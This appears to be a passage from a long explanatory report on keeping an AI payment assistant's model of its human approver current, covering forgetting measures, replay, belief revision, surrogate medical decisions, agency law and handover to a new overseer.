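*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) counts forgetting case by case because averages can hide it. Suppose the model gets 285 of 300 retention cases right both before and after the update, but has lost 12 travel cases and gained 12 software cases. Its accuracy is still 95%, although it has forgotten 4% of the set. The paper also subtracts the losses that guessing would produce. Two models that answer yes-or-no questions at random would show 25% forgetting by chance alone. For a model that is right 95% of the time before and after, the correction is only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

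The retention set must contain only answers that Mara would still give. *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues, 2025) uses a common measure of forgetting, which is a model's best earlier accuracy on a task minus its final accuracy. If the retention set includes Mara's old approvals of spoken quotes, a correct update lowers the final accuracy and is counted as forgetting. Recent random checks are a better source of cases, once the developers have removed the spoken quotes. At ten checks a day, collecting 300 cases takes a little over a month. If the update loses none of them, the developers can be 95% confident that it has forgotten less than 1% of the answers that still hold.

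The changed set is much smaller, so even if the model predicts all ten held-back refusals correctly, it could still be wrong about as many as 26% of spoken quotes. Random checks add only one such case every two days, so the developers have to keep measuring for weeks after the update. *AlpsBench* (2026), a test of assistants' memory, separates the errors in a similar way by having the assistant label each update to a stored preference as retention, addition or modification.

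### Windows and decay

A sliding window trains the model on only the latest answers. At ten answers a day, a window of 400 covers 40 days, so 40 days after the fraud it contains none of Mara's old approvals of spoken quotes. It also contains nothing about the annual trade fair, which she last dealt with ten months ago and would handle the same way again.

Exponential down-weighting lets old answers fade gradually. An answer from k answers ago gets the weight γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted answers that would give an equally precise estimate. For a long record, it is

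n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = (1 + γ) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99, an answer loses half its weight every 69 answers, or about once a week, and the effective sample size is 199, however long the record is. Spoken quotes make up 5% of requests, so the model's estimate for them rests on the equivalent of ten answers. For a kind of request that makes up 0.5%, the estimate rests on about one. With γ at 0.999, the effective sample size rises to 1,999, but an answer takes ten weeks to lose half its weight. A model that learned only from random checks would go on approving spoken quotes for about that long. No single rate suits both spoken quotes, where Mara's answers changed last month, and travel, where they haven't changed in years.

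Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, applied this weighting to language models. They started from direct preference optimization, a common way to train a model on pairs of responses, one that a person preferred and one that the person rejected. Their version minimizes

−Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(h)

Here t is the time of the person's choice, T is the present, and σ converts any number into a probability. h measures how much more the model favors the preferred response over the rejected one than it did before training. For Mara, the two responses would be "approve" and "refuse".

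Choosing γ is difficult. Son and colleagues' theory sets it at 1 − √(B/(dT)), where B is an upper limit on how much preferences change over the whole period and d is the number of features that describe a response. Developers rarely know B. In one set of experiments, Son and colleagues instead calculated γ from the date of a simulated change, so answers from just before the change had a weight of 1% or less. Developers who know when Mara's preferences changed, and on what subject, could simply remove the old answers.

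In tests with Llama 2, Son and colleagues simulated opinions that drifted from American survey answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The weighted method predicted the final opinions with more than 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for the unweighted one. The gap reached 20 points when nearly all the preferences reversed shortly before the end, but was small when 70% or fewer reversed. Mara's rule affects 5% of requests, so even a large improvement on those would barely change overall accuracy. Adding the date to each prompt hardly helped. In a simpler simulation, a sliding window eventually did about as well as gradual decay but needed more training steps.

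### Replaying old answers

Developers usually update a large model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on new examples, rather than retraining it from scratch. If the new examples are 30 refusals, the simplest pattern for the model to learn is to refuse everything. Replay prevents this by mixing old answers into the new training data, but it also brings back views that the person has withdrawn.

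Korycki and Krawczyk (2021), in *Class-Incremental Experience Replay for Continual Learning under Concept Drift*, simulated a user who likes some kinds of images and dislikes others. In half of their experiments, the user's tastes also changed, which flipped the label for a whole kind of image. The table shows each method's average accuracy across five sets of images, as a share of the accuracy of a network retrained from scratch.

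| Stored examples | Tastes stay the same | Tastes change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49–56% | 45–60% |
| Keep the earliest | 88–96% | 55–65% |
| Favor the latest | 88–93% | 74–85% |
| Group similar examples, keep their labels | 95–99% | 67–73% |
| Group similar examples, relabel groups that change | 94–100% | 92–99% |

Keeping the earliest examples works well until the user's tastes change, after which it is hardly better than storing nothing. The method in the last row tracks the latest labels near each group of similar examples. When enough of these labels contradict the group's label, the method switches the group's label and refills the group with recent examples. It also replays groups with mixed labels less often.

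This would work for Mara only if spoken quotes had their own group. If the software grouped her requests by product, each group would contain a few refusals among many approvals, and none would switch.

Ashrafee and colleagues remove the stored examples of a changed category and replace them with a few fresh ones. In their tests on images, this matched full retraining with far fewer labeled examples. Waiting for new examples to push out the old ones is much slower. By their formula, if a memory holds 20 equally common kinds of request, 40 new answers about spoken quotes displace only about two old answers about spoken quotes. Larger memories worsened the damage from a change, probably because they kept outdated examples longer.

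Their method detects a change from the model's uncertainty about new images. Mara's new rule doesn't make her model less certain, so her developers have to use her answers to decide which examples to remove. They can move the 300 approvals from the replay set to an archive and mark them as superseded. They should also replay approvals of written quotes for similar goods. Otherwise, if most of the 30 refusals were for office chairs, the model might learn to predict that she'll refuse any office chair.

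### Limiting changes to the model's weights

Another approach needs no old answers during the update. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a penalty on moving the weights, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, that mattered most for earlier learning:

loss = loss on the new answers + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value before the update, and Fᵢ estimates how strongly the model's earlier predictions depend on it. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty for changing the weights. If the developers calculate Fᵢ from Mara's whole record, the penalty also protects the weights that predict her 300 outdated approvals. They can leave those approvals out of the calculation, but the same weights may also help to predict her judgments about travel.

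*In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) found that contradicting what a model has learned is unusually damaging. The researchers trained GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older language models, on 2,000 facts and then on 1,000 more. When the second batch was about new subjects, the models mostly kept the first. When it contradicted facts they had already learned, they also lost unrelated facts. Confining the update to rarely used parts of the network helped with new subjects but didn't solve the problem with contradictions. The damage to Mara's model would probably be milder, because one new rule about quotes is a far smaller change than a thousand contradictions, and the models in the study are small by current standards.

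How much a model forgets during ordinary fine-tuning varies widely. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), training models to reproduce example answers lowered their scores on general abilities, such as following instructions, by 33.2 percentage points on average. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that models forgot more when training moved their outputs further from the original model's. But Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 models before and after the kinds of training developers commonly use, and mostly found low to moderate forgetting.

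In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) attribute much of the reported forgetting to the choice of training settings. They fine-tuned a model to use software tools with two combinations of learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and batch size (the number of examples per adjustment). The gentler combination scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but retained 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities. On chemistry questions, choosing settings by performance on the new task alone gained 2.2 points on that task but lost 7.1 points elsewhere.

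Good settings didn't always solve the problem. On questions from the American bar exam, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's earlier ability by 9.9 points even with the best settings. Another method trains the model on its own answers, guided by a copy that has seen the correct ones. With this method, the model learned more and its earlier ability fell by only 5.4 points.

Mara's developers could set a forgetting budget, using one of Joshi and colleagues' selection rules. They would try several settings, discard any that lose more than 1% of the retention set, and choose the one that does best on the changed set. They need further answers for the final measurement, since the chosen settings may have done well by chance on the cases used to select them. Monitoring the training can't replace the retention set. Joshi and colleagues tracked how far the weights moved and how well the model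 fit the new task, and neither measure signaled severe forgetting. However, all these studies measured general skills and knowledge, so it is still uncertain how easily a model forgets one person's judgments.

### Dated records and outdated memories

If the overseer model is a language model that reads notes about Mara before each prediction, the developers can update it by editing a note, without changing the weights. One entry might read "Accepts spoken quotes. Based on 300 approvals up to August. Superseded September 14." The next would read "Refuses spoken quotes. Based on 40 refusals. Not yet confirmed for voicemail." Clemente and colleagues argue for keeping both old and new knowledge, with dates, as people do when they remember that Pluto used to count as a planet. A dated record also lets the developers undo a mistaken update.

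Language models often fail to recognize when new information makes an earlier memory outdated. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 scenarios in which the user's new statement doesn't mention the memory it makes outdated. For example, a user who cycles to work later reports a broken leg. The best model tested in May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of questions correctly overall. The paper also introduces CUPMem, a memory system that checks old entries whenever new information arrives and marks each as current, outdated, replaced or unknown. It also checks entries on subjects the user didn't mention, so a broken leg prompts it to check the entry about cycling. CUPMem raised the score of GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, from 8.7% to 68.0%.

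The table separates changes to the remembered fact itself, such as a move to a new city, from knock-on changes like the broken leg.

| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro: same fact | Gemini 3.1 Pro: knock-on | CUPMem: same fact | CUPMem: knock-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| The user cycles every day, so can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
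| Can you suggest a commute for this week? | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

Gemini usually recognized that a fact was outdated when asked directly, but tended to go along with a request that assumed the fact was still true. CUPMem did well on both but poorly on ordinary advice, where nothing in the question points to the change. An overseer model is used in conditions much like those in the third row, because a payment request doesn't mention that Mara has changed her mind. Her developers should therefore test both whether the model can repeat a new entry and whether the entry changes the model's decisions.

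*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) studied changes in preference over six months of simulated conversation. In one example, a user who enjoys philosophical discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct advice, but never says so. Each question offers five replies, and when the preference has changed, one of them usually fits the old preference. All 25 models in the main test chose this outdated reply more often than they would have if their errors were spread evenly across the four wrong replies. The excess was modest, as the outdated reply made up 29.2% of wrong answers on average, compared with an expected 25%. Models were also only 2.7 points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of their errors had causes other than the change in preference.

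Searching the history for relevant passages made the results worse. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 52.1% to between 40% and 43% on changed preferences, because the conversation about the new job never mentions the style of advice, so a search for that style doesn't find it. Replacing the relevant conversations with notes also lowered scores, even though the models taking the notes were told to record changed preferences. GPT-6 Astra answered 27.0% of questions correctly from the conversations and 21.5% from its notes, and Gemini 4 Argon fell from 58.0% to 42.0%. If Mara's assistant had only a report of the fraud, it might likewise fail to work out what the fraud meant for spoken quotes.

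### What belief revision says to keep

Logicians have studied how to accept a new statement that conflicts with old ones. The best-known theory is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents beliefs as a set K of statements, together with everything that follows from them. If a new statement p is compatible with K, the believer adds it and keeps everything else. If not, the believer first gives up enough of K to make room:

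K * p = (K ÷ not-p) + p

The symbol * stands for revision, ÷ for giving up a belief and + for adding one. The guiding idea is to give up as little as possible, so learning that Mara refuses spoken quotes should not change the model's beliefs about hotel prices.

AGM doesn't determine which beliefs to give up. Suppose the assistant believes that Mara approves fairly priced requests from known suppliers, and that a request for chairs meets both conditions. She refuses it. The assistant could conclude that the price wasn't fair, or it could keep believing that the price was fair and add an exception to the rule. The exception could cover all spoken quotes, everything from that supplier, or only those chairs. Any of these changes would restore consistency. To choose among them, the assistant needs a ranking of how firmly it holds each belief, which AGM takes as given. An exception for those chairs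 alone would change the fewest predictions, but the assistant would learn almost nothing from it about the next request.

The formal rules are also weaker than the guiding idea. The logician Rohit Parikh pointed out that a believer who responds to any conflict by forgetting everything except the new statement satisfies them all. He proposed an extra condition to protect beliefs about unrelated subjects. For an overseer model, the retention set serves this purpose by showing whether unrelated judgments have survived the update.

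Two further assumptions of AGM fit Mara badly. AGM revision always adds the new statement, so a single refusal on a bad afternoon would rewrite the model of her. It is also suited to learning more about an unchanging world, which would make her earlier approvals look like errors. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon later gave separate rules for beliefs about a world that has changed. A dated record can preserve the fact that Mara's approvals were correct when she gave them.

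### Asking for the reason and scope

Mara can supply the ranking that AGM lacks. If she says that spoken quotes are too easy to fake, the developers know that a price left on voicemail probably raises the same problem, and that she doesn't object to chairs or to the supplier.

When Li and colleagues added a sentence to HorizonBench in which the user stated the change in preference, accuracy rose by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. A paraphrase that never named the new preference worked almost as well. A similar sentence from Mara might help her assistant, though HorizonBench's users were simulated and their statements were always true.

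Reasons also improved the written rules that Netflix's AI judges follow. When Kong and colleagues' raters fail a message, they write down why. A language model then revises the judge's rules based on the judge's errors. One version used only the wrong verdicts, while the other also used cases where the judge rejected a bad message for a different reason than the rater's. On two of three criteria, the version with reasons made the judge better at catching bad messages, and on the third there was little room to improve. On one criterion, revisions based on verdicts alone did so much harm that the procedure restored the original rules. On another, using reasons made the judge reject more good messages. The experiment compared verdicts with verdicts plus reasons, so it doesn't show how many answers one stated rule can replace.

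A rule can cover more kinds of request than a sample can. Suppose five yes-or-no features might matter to Mara: whether the item costs over $500, whether the supplier is new, whether the request is urgent, whether it is for travel, and whether it is a repeat order. That makes 32 kinds of spoken-quote request. The rule "No spoken quotes, except for same-day repairs" covers all of them. If all 32 are equally common and the developers choose 40 requests at random, about nine kinds will not appear in the sample.

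The 40 answers have a different advantage, because they show what Mara does with a real request. People often state rules more broadly than they apply them. Just after the fraud, she might say "get everything in writing" and still expect the assistant to pay for a $9 taxi. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examines a similar problem in chatbots, where a remembered line such as "Prefers short, simple answers" can lead the chatbot to leave out information the user needs for a decision. People also misjudge their own standards, as some did in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues.

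People can also follow a rule too literally. If Mara bans spoken quotes, her staff might phone the supplier, type up the price themselves and attach it as a written quote. This satisfies her rule but not her reason for it, so the assistant needs to know both.

The developers can test Mara's rule on old requests. They run the model with and without the rule, list the requests where the prediction changes, and pick about eight that differ in price, urgency and supplier. Mara answers those without seeing either prediction, which takes less of her time than a normal day's checks. If she approves the taxi request, they add an exception for small amounts and test that too.

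They should include some requests just outside the rule, because one event can change several related preferences. Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate, before and after a planned experience, six preferences it might affect. For 17.5% of the experiences that went ahead, between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may be noise, but the result is still a reason to ask Mara about missing receipts as well as voicemail.

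Until she answers, the developers can mark these cases as unknown and send them to her. Her later answers may still conflict with her rule. If she approves three spoken quotes in a row from a plumber she has used for years, the developers should ask her whether she wants an exception for him or has been approving too quickly.

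## When the overseer is the same person in new circumstances

Asking Mara settles a doubt only if somebody can reach her and she still has authority over the decision. Suppose her employer moves software purchases to the IT department. The assistant's model correctly predicts that she would approve a license renewal, but the decision is no longer hers. Suppose instead that her budget doubles and she starts approving laptops she used to refuse. The model is now wrong about her, but she has as much authority as before. The table covers these cases and some others.

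| Change | Does the old model predict her answer? | Does her answer carry authority? |
|---|---|---|
| Her budget doubles | Less well, because the same price now matters less to her | Yes |
| She loses control of software purchases | Probably | Not over software |
| She spends three months where nobody can reach her | Probably at first, and less as the office changes without her | Yes, but she isn't giving any answers |
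| A head injury leaves her confused | Poorly | Not until she can follow what she is approving |
| A director threatens to dismiss her unless she pays his brother | No, if it learned from answers she gave freely | No |
| She buys shares in a supplier she has always used | Probably | Not on that supplier's invoices, unless her employer agrees |
| She dies | It still outputs what she would have said | No |

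The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) summarizes American law on similar cases between people, where an agent acts on behalf of a principal. An individual can act through an agent only if she would have the legal capacity to act in person when the agent acts. By the same reasoning, the assistant can't buy software for Mara once she can no longer buy it herself, even if she approved renewals last month.

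The same text allows Mara, as her employer's agent, to resolve the conflict of interest by getting the employer's consent to a purchase she profits from, if she first discloses every fact that could reasonably affect its decision. The consent must cover either a specific transaction or a type of transaction that is likely to come up in the ordinary course of her work. The assistant can't learn about her shares from her past approvals, so somebody has to record them where it can check.

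When Mara answers under the director's threat, the old model predicts her answer incorrectly, but its prediction is closer to her own judgment than her answer is. The mismatch is a reason to have somebody else look at the payment, although an honest change of mind would produce the same mismatch.

### How well relatives predict patients' choices

When a patient can't make a medical decision, a surrogate, usually a relative, makes it for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that, under the standard of substituted judgment, the surrogate tries to reach the decision the patient would have made. If nobody knows enough about the patient's wishes, the surrogate chooses what would be best for them.

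In 2006, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed studies of how accurately surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. Patients said whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator in imagined situations, and their surrogates separately guessed the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports that the review covered 16 studies, 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin assigned by law. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median agreement of 71%, with the middle half of the results between 64% and 75%.

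High agreement can also make surrogates look more accurate than they are. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patient-surrogate pairs considered treatments for a stroke. Surrogates were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug, but 97.5% of the patients wanted it, so a surrogate who always guessed yes would have done better. Across four scenarios, overall agreement was 76.5%, but kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.02 to 0.18. Mara's developers should likewise compare the overseer model with one that always predicts yes.

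The evidence is mixed on whether surrogates do better after discussing the patient's wishes. The 2006 review found no significant improvement. *I Wish I Knew* describes research in which such conversations only made surrogates less likely to say that they didn't know. However, the dementia review includes one study in which earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy, and another in which surrogates did better after hearing the patient talk about their values.

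These studies compare surrogates' guesses with the answers of patients who could still respond. Wishes about treatment often change with illness, so a surrogate who correctly guesses a patient's earlier answer may still be wrong about what the patient would want now.

### Patient preference predictors

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, an algorithm that would estimate a patient's wishes from a survey of people with similar characteristics, such as age and gender. Critics objected that a decision about one patient should rest on that patient's own values. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues therefore proposed training a language model on the patient's own emails, health records, questionnaire answers and past treatment decisions. The model would predict which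 treatment the patient would want and how strongly, as well as how the patient would want others to decide, including how much say the family should have.

Nobody had completed and formally tested this design by April 2026, but related systems have predicted patients' choices about as accurately as relatives do. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 people in Switzerland and reached at most 70.6% accuracy. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 correctly predicted about 70% of choices from samples of each patient's answers. In a separate experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then stopped improving.

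Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, hope for about 85% accuracy, citing language models that simulated people from long interviews. But that 85% is relative to how often people matched their own answers two weeks later. In the survey results discussed earlier, a relative score of 91% corresponded to an actual match of only 72%.

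Much of the 2026 paper answers critics. One objection is that nobody can check a prediction about a patient who can't answer, because the patient may die, or may recover with a view that the illness has changed. Earp and colleagues reply that this is equally true of relatives' guesses, so researchers should compare both methods on people who can still answer. Other critics worry that families will find it hard to argue with a number. Earp and colleagues propose making the predictor optional and keeping people responsible for the decision. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea, but a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use the predictions.

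A more basic question is whether the predictor should model a patient's answers or their deeper values. Suppose a patient always refused injections because of a morbid fear of needles. A model of their answers would predict another refusal, while a model of their deeper values might predict consent. Earp and colleagues prefer to model deeper values, but testing such a model against people's stated choices would count some of its intended predictions as errors.

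*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects the personalized predictor and proposes a different AI tool. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* favors tools that help people make their own choices. The predictor could also be used this way. Earp and colleagues credit two of their commentators, Ballantyne and Style, with suggesting that it draft an advance directive, a set of instructions for future care, which the patient could correct and approve while still able to. Before Mara takes a long leave, her assistant could likewise draft instructions from its predictions, and those she approved would become her own answers rather than predictions.

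### Dworkin and Dresser on earlier wishes

Even a real answer may lose its authority if the person who gave it changes enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who sees her intellect as central to who she is and instructs doctors not to prolong her life if she develops dementia. Once she has it, she no longer cares about her intellect, but she enjoys gardening and music. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought doctors should still follow her instruction. Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, thinks they sometimes should not follow such instructions.

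In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) gives the example of a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. Dworkin thinks that if the man begs while clear-headed, doctors should give him the blood, even if they are confident that he will regret it tomorrow. If he begs because an accident has left him deranged, Dworkin thinks they should withhold it, at least if he would recover and be appalled to have received it. The man would regret the transfusion in both cases, but he can cancel his earlier decision only while he is clear-headed. Dworkin calls the authority of such an earlier decision precedent autonomy.

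The table lists the premises used to apply this argument to dementia, with objections from Dresser and the philosophers Seana Shiffrin and Agnieszka Jaworska.

| Premise | Dworkin's reason | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is the same person who gave the instruction | Identity survives even the most serious dementia | If memory and character make someone the same person, a different individual may now exist, whom the earlier one has no right to govern (Dresser) |
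| Autonomy protects a person's power to shape a whole life by their own values | We let people smoke, or give up treatment so that others can have it, so autonomy can't exist only to protect their welfare | It also protects control over one's present experience, which many patients can still exercise (Shiffrin) |
| A patient with serious dementia has lost that power, so their present wishes can't cancel the instruction | Their choices contradict each other or follow no coherent set of values | Some patients still value things, such as family ties, and only need help to act on those values (Jaworska) |
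| Honoring the instruction still does the patient some good | A sailor's wish to preserve his boat can matter after his death | A decision made now can affect only the present and future, so it should serve the patient as they are now (Dresser) |
| A competent person can decide in advance how this stage of life should go | The decision concerns the kind of life they want to have led | People overestimate how bad a disability will be, and patients often adapt (Dresser) |

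Dworkin accepts that if the woman now pleads for life-saving treatment, respecting her autonomy means withholding it. In his view, others may have humane reasons to treat her anyway, but they would be overriding her autonomy. Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, argues that doctors should sometimes disregard an instruction to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and participate in their lives. Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, adds that families and professionals should assess how each option would affect the patient and reject those that would be painful or distressing.

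Dresser's point about poor forecasts is strongest when someone refuses treatment because they expect to be miserable. It is weaker when someone knows they might be content but doesn't want their life to end that way. Doctors therefore need to know why the person gave an instruction as well as what it requires.

Mara's assistant usually has only a prediction, not an instruction or a reason. Dworkin argues that precedent autonomy requires a decision the patient actually made with the present circumstances in mind. To him, a guess at what the patient would have chosen, however well it fits their character, is only evidence about what is good for them. Dresser would limit even actual instructions, so her argument gives no extra authority to a guess. Courts have sometimes relied on such guesses, though. Dworkin mentions a family who persuaded a judge to end a man's treatment because he had once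 been vigorous and active.

### Self-binding directives

Some people with bipolar or psychotic disorders write a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, in which they consent while well to hospital admission and treatment that they expect to refuse in a crisis. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that they can't revoke the directive in the circumstances for which they wrote it.

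Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, compare three legal systems. Only the Netherlands has specific rules for these directives:

- The person must be at least 16 and have the mental capacity to decide, which an independent physician must assess.
- The person writes the directive in consultation with the professional who treats them.
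- It describes the circumstances that call for involuntary treatment and gives specific instructions for that treatment.
- It sets a maximum duration and the conditions under which treatment must stop.

German law doesn't let people set their own conditions for involuntary treatment. In England and Wales, a directive can inform the decision to admit someone, but two doctors and a specialist social worker must still agree that admission is necessary.

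Self-binding directives are meant to start treatment when warning signs first appear, but people may still have capacity then. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* identifies this as the main concern, because doctors must be sure that the person can no longer decide before they overrule a refusal. Dutch authorization can also take more than four weeks, which may be too long for early treatment. A Dutch interview study, also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, reports that very few people have completed a directive since the rules began in 2008. Patients, relatives and professionals also worried that someone might pressure a person into signing, or that the content would go out of date. Scholten and colleagues suggest including a trusted relative or a neutral person when the directive is written.

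Mara could use a milder version. Before an operation, she could tell the assistant that any payment over $5,000 in the two weeks afterwards needs a named colleague's confirmation as well as hers. If her mind turns out to be clear, some payments will be delayed unnecessarily. An instruction to keep paying even if she later said stop would be much more dangerous, because the assistant would have to judge whether she was fit to stop it.

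### When an agent's authority ends

In American law, an agent's authority normally ends when the principal dies or loses the capacity to do the act in question. *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?* quotes the older rule, under which the principal's death generally ended the authority even if the agent hadn't heard about it. Under the American Law Institute's newer text, the authority ends only once the agent has notice that the principal has died, that the incapacity is permanent, or that a court has found that the principal lacks capacity.

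The exception is a written document that gives the agent authority despite the principal's incapacity, usually a durable power of attorney. Under the Virginia Code, the principal's incapacity ends a power of attorney only if the power isn't durable. The passage of time alone doesn't end the power unless the document sets a limit. Even with a durable power, the Arizona Legislature's *Revocation; termination; effect; notice* protects actions after the principal's death only if the agent acted in good faith and didn't know about the death.

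A principal's absence by itself changes less than death or incapacity does. Under a 2010 version of the California Code, people dealing with the affairs of someone who is officially missing are treated as not knowing of a death or incapacity until they receive notice of an official finding. The agent can therefore keep acting for a long time, even though nobody can ask the missing principal anything.

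Under these rules, an agent gets authority from something the principal said or did, interpreted reasonably, so predicting that the principal would approve isn't enough. But the agent loses that authority when circumstances should lead them to conclude that the principal would no longer agree.

### While nobody can reach the overseer

These rules apply to an AI assistant only by analogy, and the notice rule for incapacity suits it poorly. That rule protects human agents who act honestly by letting them keep working until they have firm evidence of incapacity. An AI assistant can instead pause at the first credible sign that Mara is seriously ill, and a person can restart it if the sign was false.

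If Mara is merely away, her standing permissions can continue, but she stops giving real answers, so the random checks stop too. At its usual error rate, the assistant makes about 300 wrong decisions in a month. If each of her rules has a 0.1% chance of changing on any day, as in the earlier example, the chance that a given rule has changed after 30 days is 3%. With 20 separate rules, the chance that at least one has changed is 45%. She may also not have heard about events that would change her answer, such as the fraud.

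The developers could therefore let each permission expire 52 days after her last real answer about it, when the chance of a change passes 5%. If she last answered about repairs 40 days before leaving, the assistant could approve repairs for only the first 12 days of her absence. Asking her about every rule just before she leaves would restart the 52 days for each one. A report of fraud, a new budget or a change in her job should end the affected permissions at once.

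| Request during her absence | Who decides | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, reversible and covered by an instruction she approved before leaving | The assistant, on predicted approval | Until the date she set or the 52-day limit, whichever comes first |
| Routine, but not covered by any instruction | A deputy, with the prediction as evidence | Until she returns |
| Difficult to reverse, or unlike anything she has decided | A deputy, who sees the prediction only after forming a view | Until she returns |
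| A decision she reserved for herself | Nobody, unless it is urgent and her employer authorizes someone | Until she returns |

Mara and her employer should name the deputy in advance, since the assistant shouldn't choose who supervises it. The deputy can also take over the random checks, but a disagreement might mean only that the deputy and Mara have different standards.

If Mara becomes incapacitated, even her approved instructions should continue only if her employer agreed to that in writing beforehand, as with a durable power of attorney. Otherwise the employer decides, because the money and the authority to spend it were always the employer's. For a personal assistant that pays someone's household bills, the decision would pass to whoever holds that person's durable power of attorney or to a court-appointed guardian. If the overseer dies, the assistant should stop acting on predicted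 approval as soon as it learns of the death, even for a bill the person had approved every month for years.

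## When a new overseer takes over

Mara takes a job elsewhere and Ivo replaces her. He now has the authority to approve the department's spending, but the assistant's overseer model has learned only from her. People will know about this change without an alarm. The definition of a stale model doesn't cover it, because that definition is based on comparing a person's present answers with their earlier ones, and Ivo has no earlier answers. The developers have to decide how much of the old model to use for him.

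### What the old model contains

Part of the model is knowledge about the work, such as what a normal repair costs and when the annual trade fair is. Ivo should inherit this, because it is true whoever holds the post. But the model may contain only the facts that helped predict Mara's answers. If she never cared about late deliveries, it may have no information about which suppliers are late, so Ivo should get the underlying records too.

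Another part reflects rules that belong to the office, such as the employer's ban on first-class flights. These bind Ivo until someone with the authority changes them. They are hard to identify, because company rules and personal habits both appear in a record of approvals as consistent refusals. Mara's rule about written quotes could be either. She announced it to her staff as head of the department, so it arguably lasts until Ivo repeals it. But she adopted it after one fraud, and he may prefer a different safeguard. The assistant should keep the rule for now, tell him who made it and ask whether he wants it. If he doesn't, the department will have lost some time but no money.

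Mara's personal judgments, such as how much to pay for a hotel, are only evidence of what Ivo might think. Staff have planned around those judgments, which is a reason to keep them, and someone may already have arranged a conference that Mara would have approved. Ivo can honor such plans one at a time without having the assistant keep predicting what Mara would decide.

Mara trusted the assistant enough to let it pay software renewals without asking, and she checked only 5% of its decisions. She had two good reasons: it read invoices accurately, and its predictions matched her answers 95% of the time. The first reason still holds under Ivo, but the second doesn't, so he should decide for himself how much to trust it. One objection is that the law usually lets a delegation continue when an official leaves.

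### Delegations that outlast an official

A US Justice Department opinion treats it as axiomatic that a valid delegation of authority lasts until someone with the power to revoke it does so, regardless of who has since left office, unless the law or the delegation sets a limit. It relies on a 1962 case, *United States v. Morton Salt*. An acting official had authorized government attorneys to appear before a grand jury, and the court held that they could still do so under his successor. The Tenth Circuit followed that decision in *United States v. Kerr* (1983), although it noted that *Morton Salt* may have concerned a more day-to-day matter.

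Judges have been less comfortable when the power is serious. In *United States v. Mallory* (District of Maryland, 1981), a new Attorney General had relied on his predecessor's choice of the official who could authorize wiretap applications, instead of choosing one himself. The court accepted this as lawful but was "skeptical about the wisdom" of it.

It is reasonable for delegations to stay in force under a new overseer who can find and cancel each one. According to guidance from New Zealand's Public Service Commission (2023), chief executives of government departments can delegate only in writing, can attach conditions, can revoke the delegation at any time and remain responsible for what the delegate does. The rules are stricter for delegates outside the public service, who are probably the better comparison for an AI assistant. A minister must approve the delegation, the chief executive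 must clearly identify the delegated power, and the department's annual report must assess how well the delegate used it.

Mara's assistant may have no such document. It makes many of its decisions by predicting what its overseer would approve, so Ivo has no written permission to revoke in those cases.

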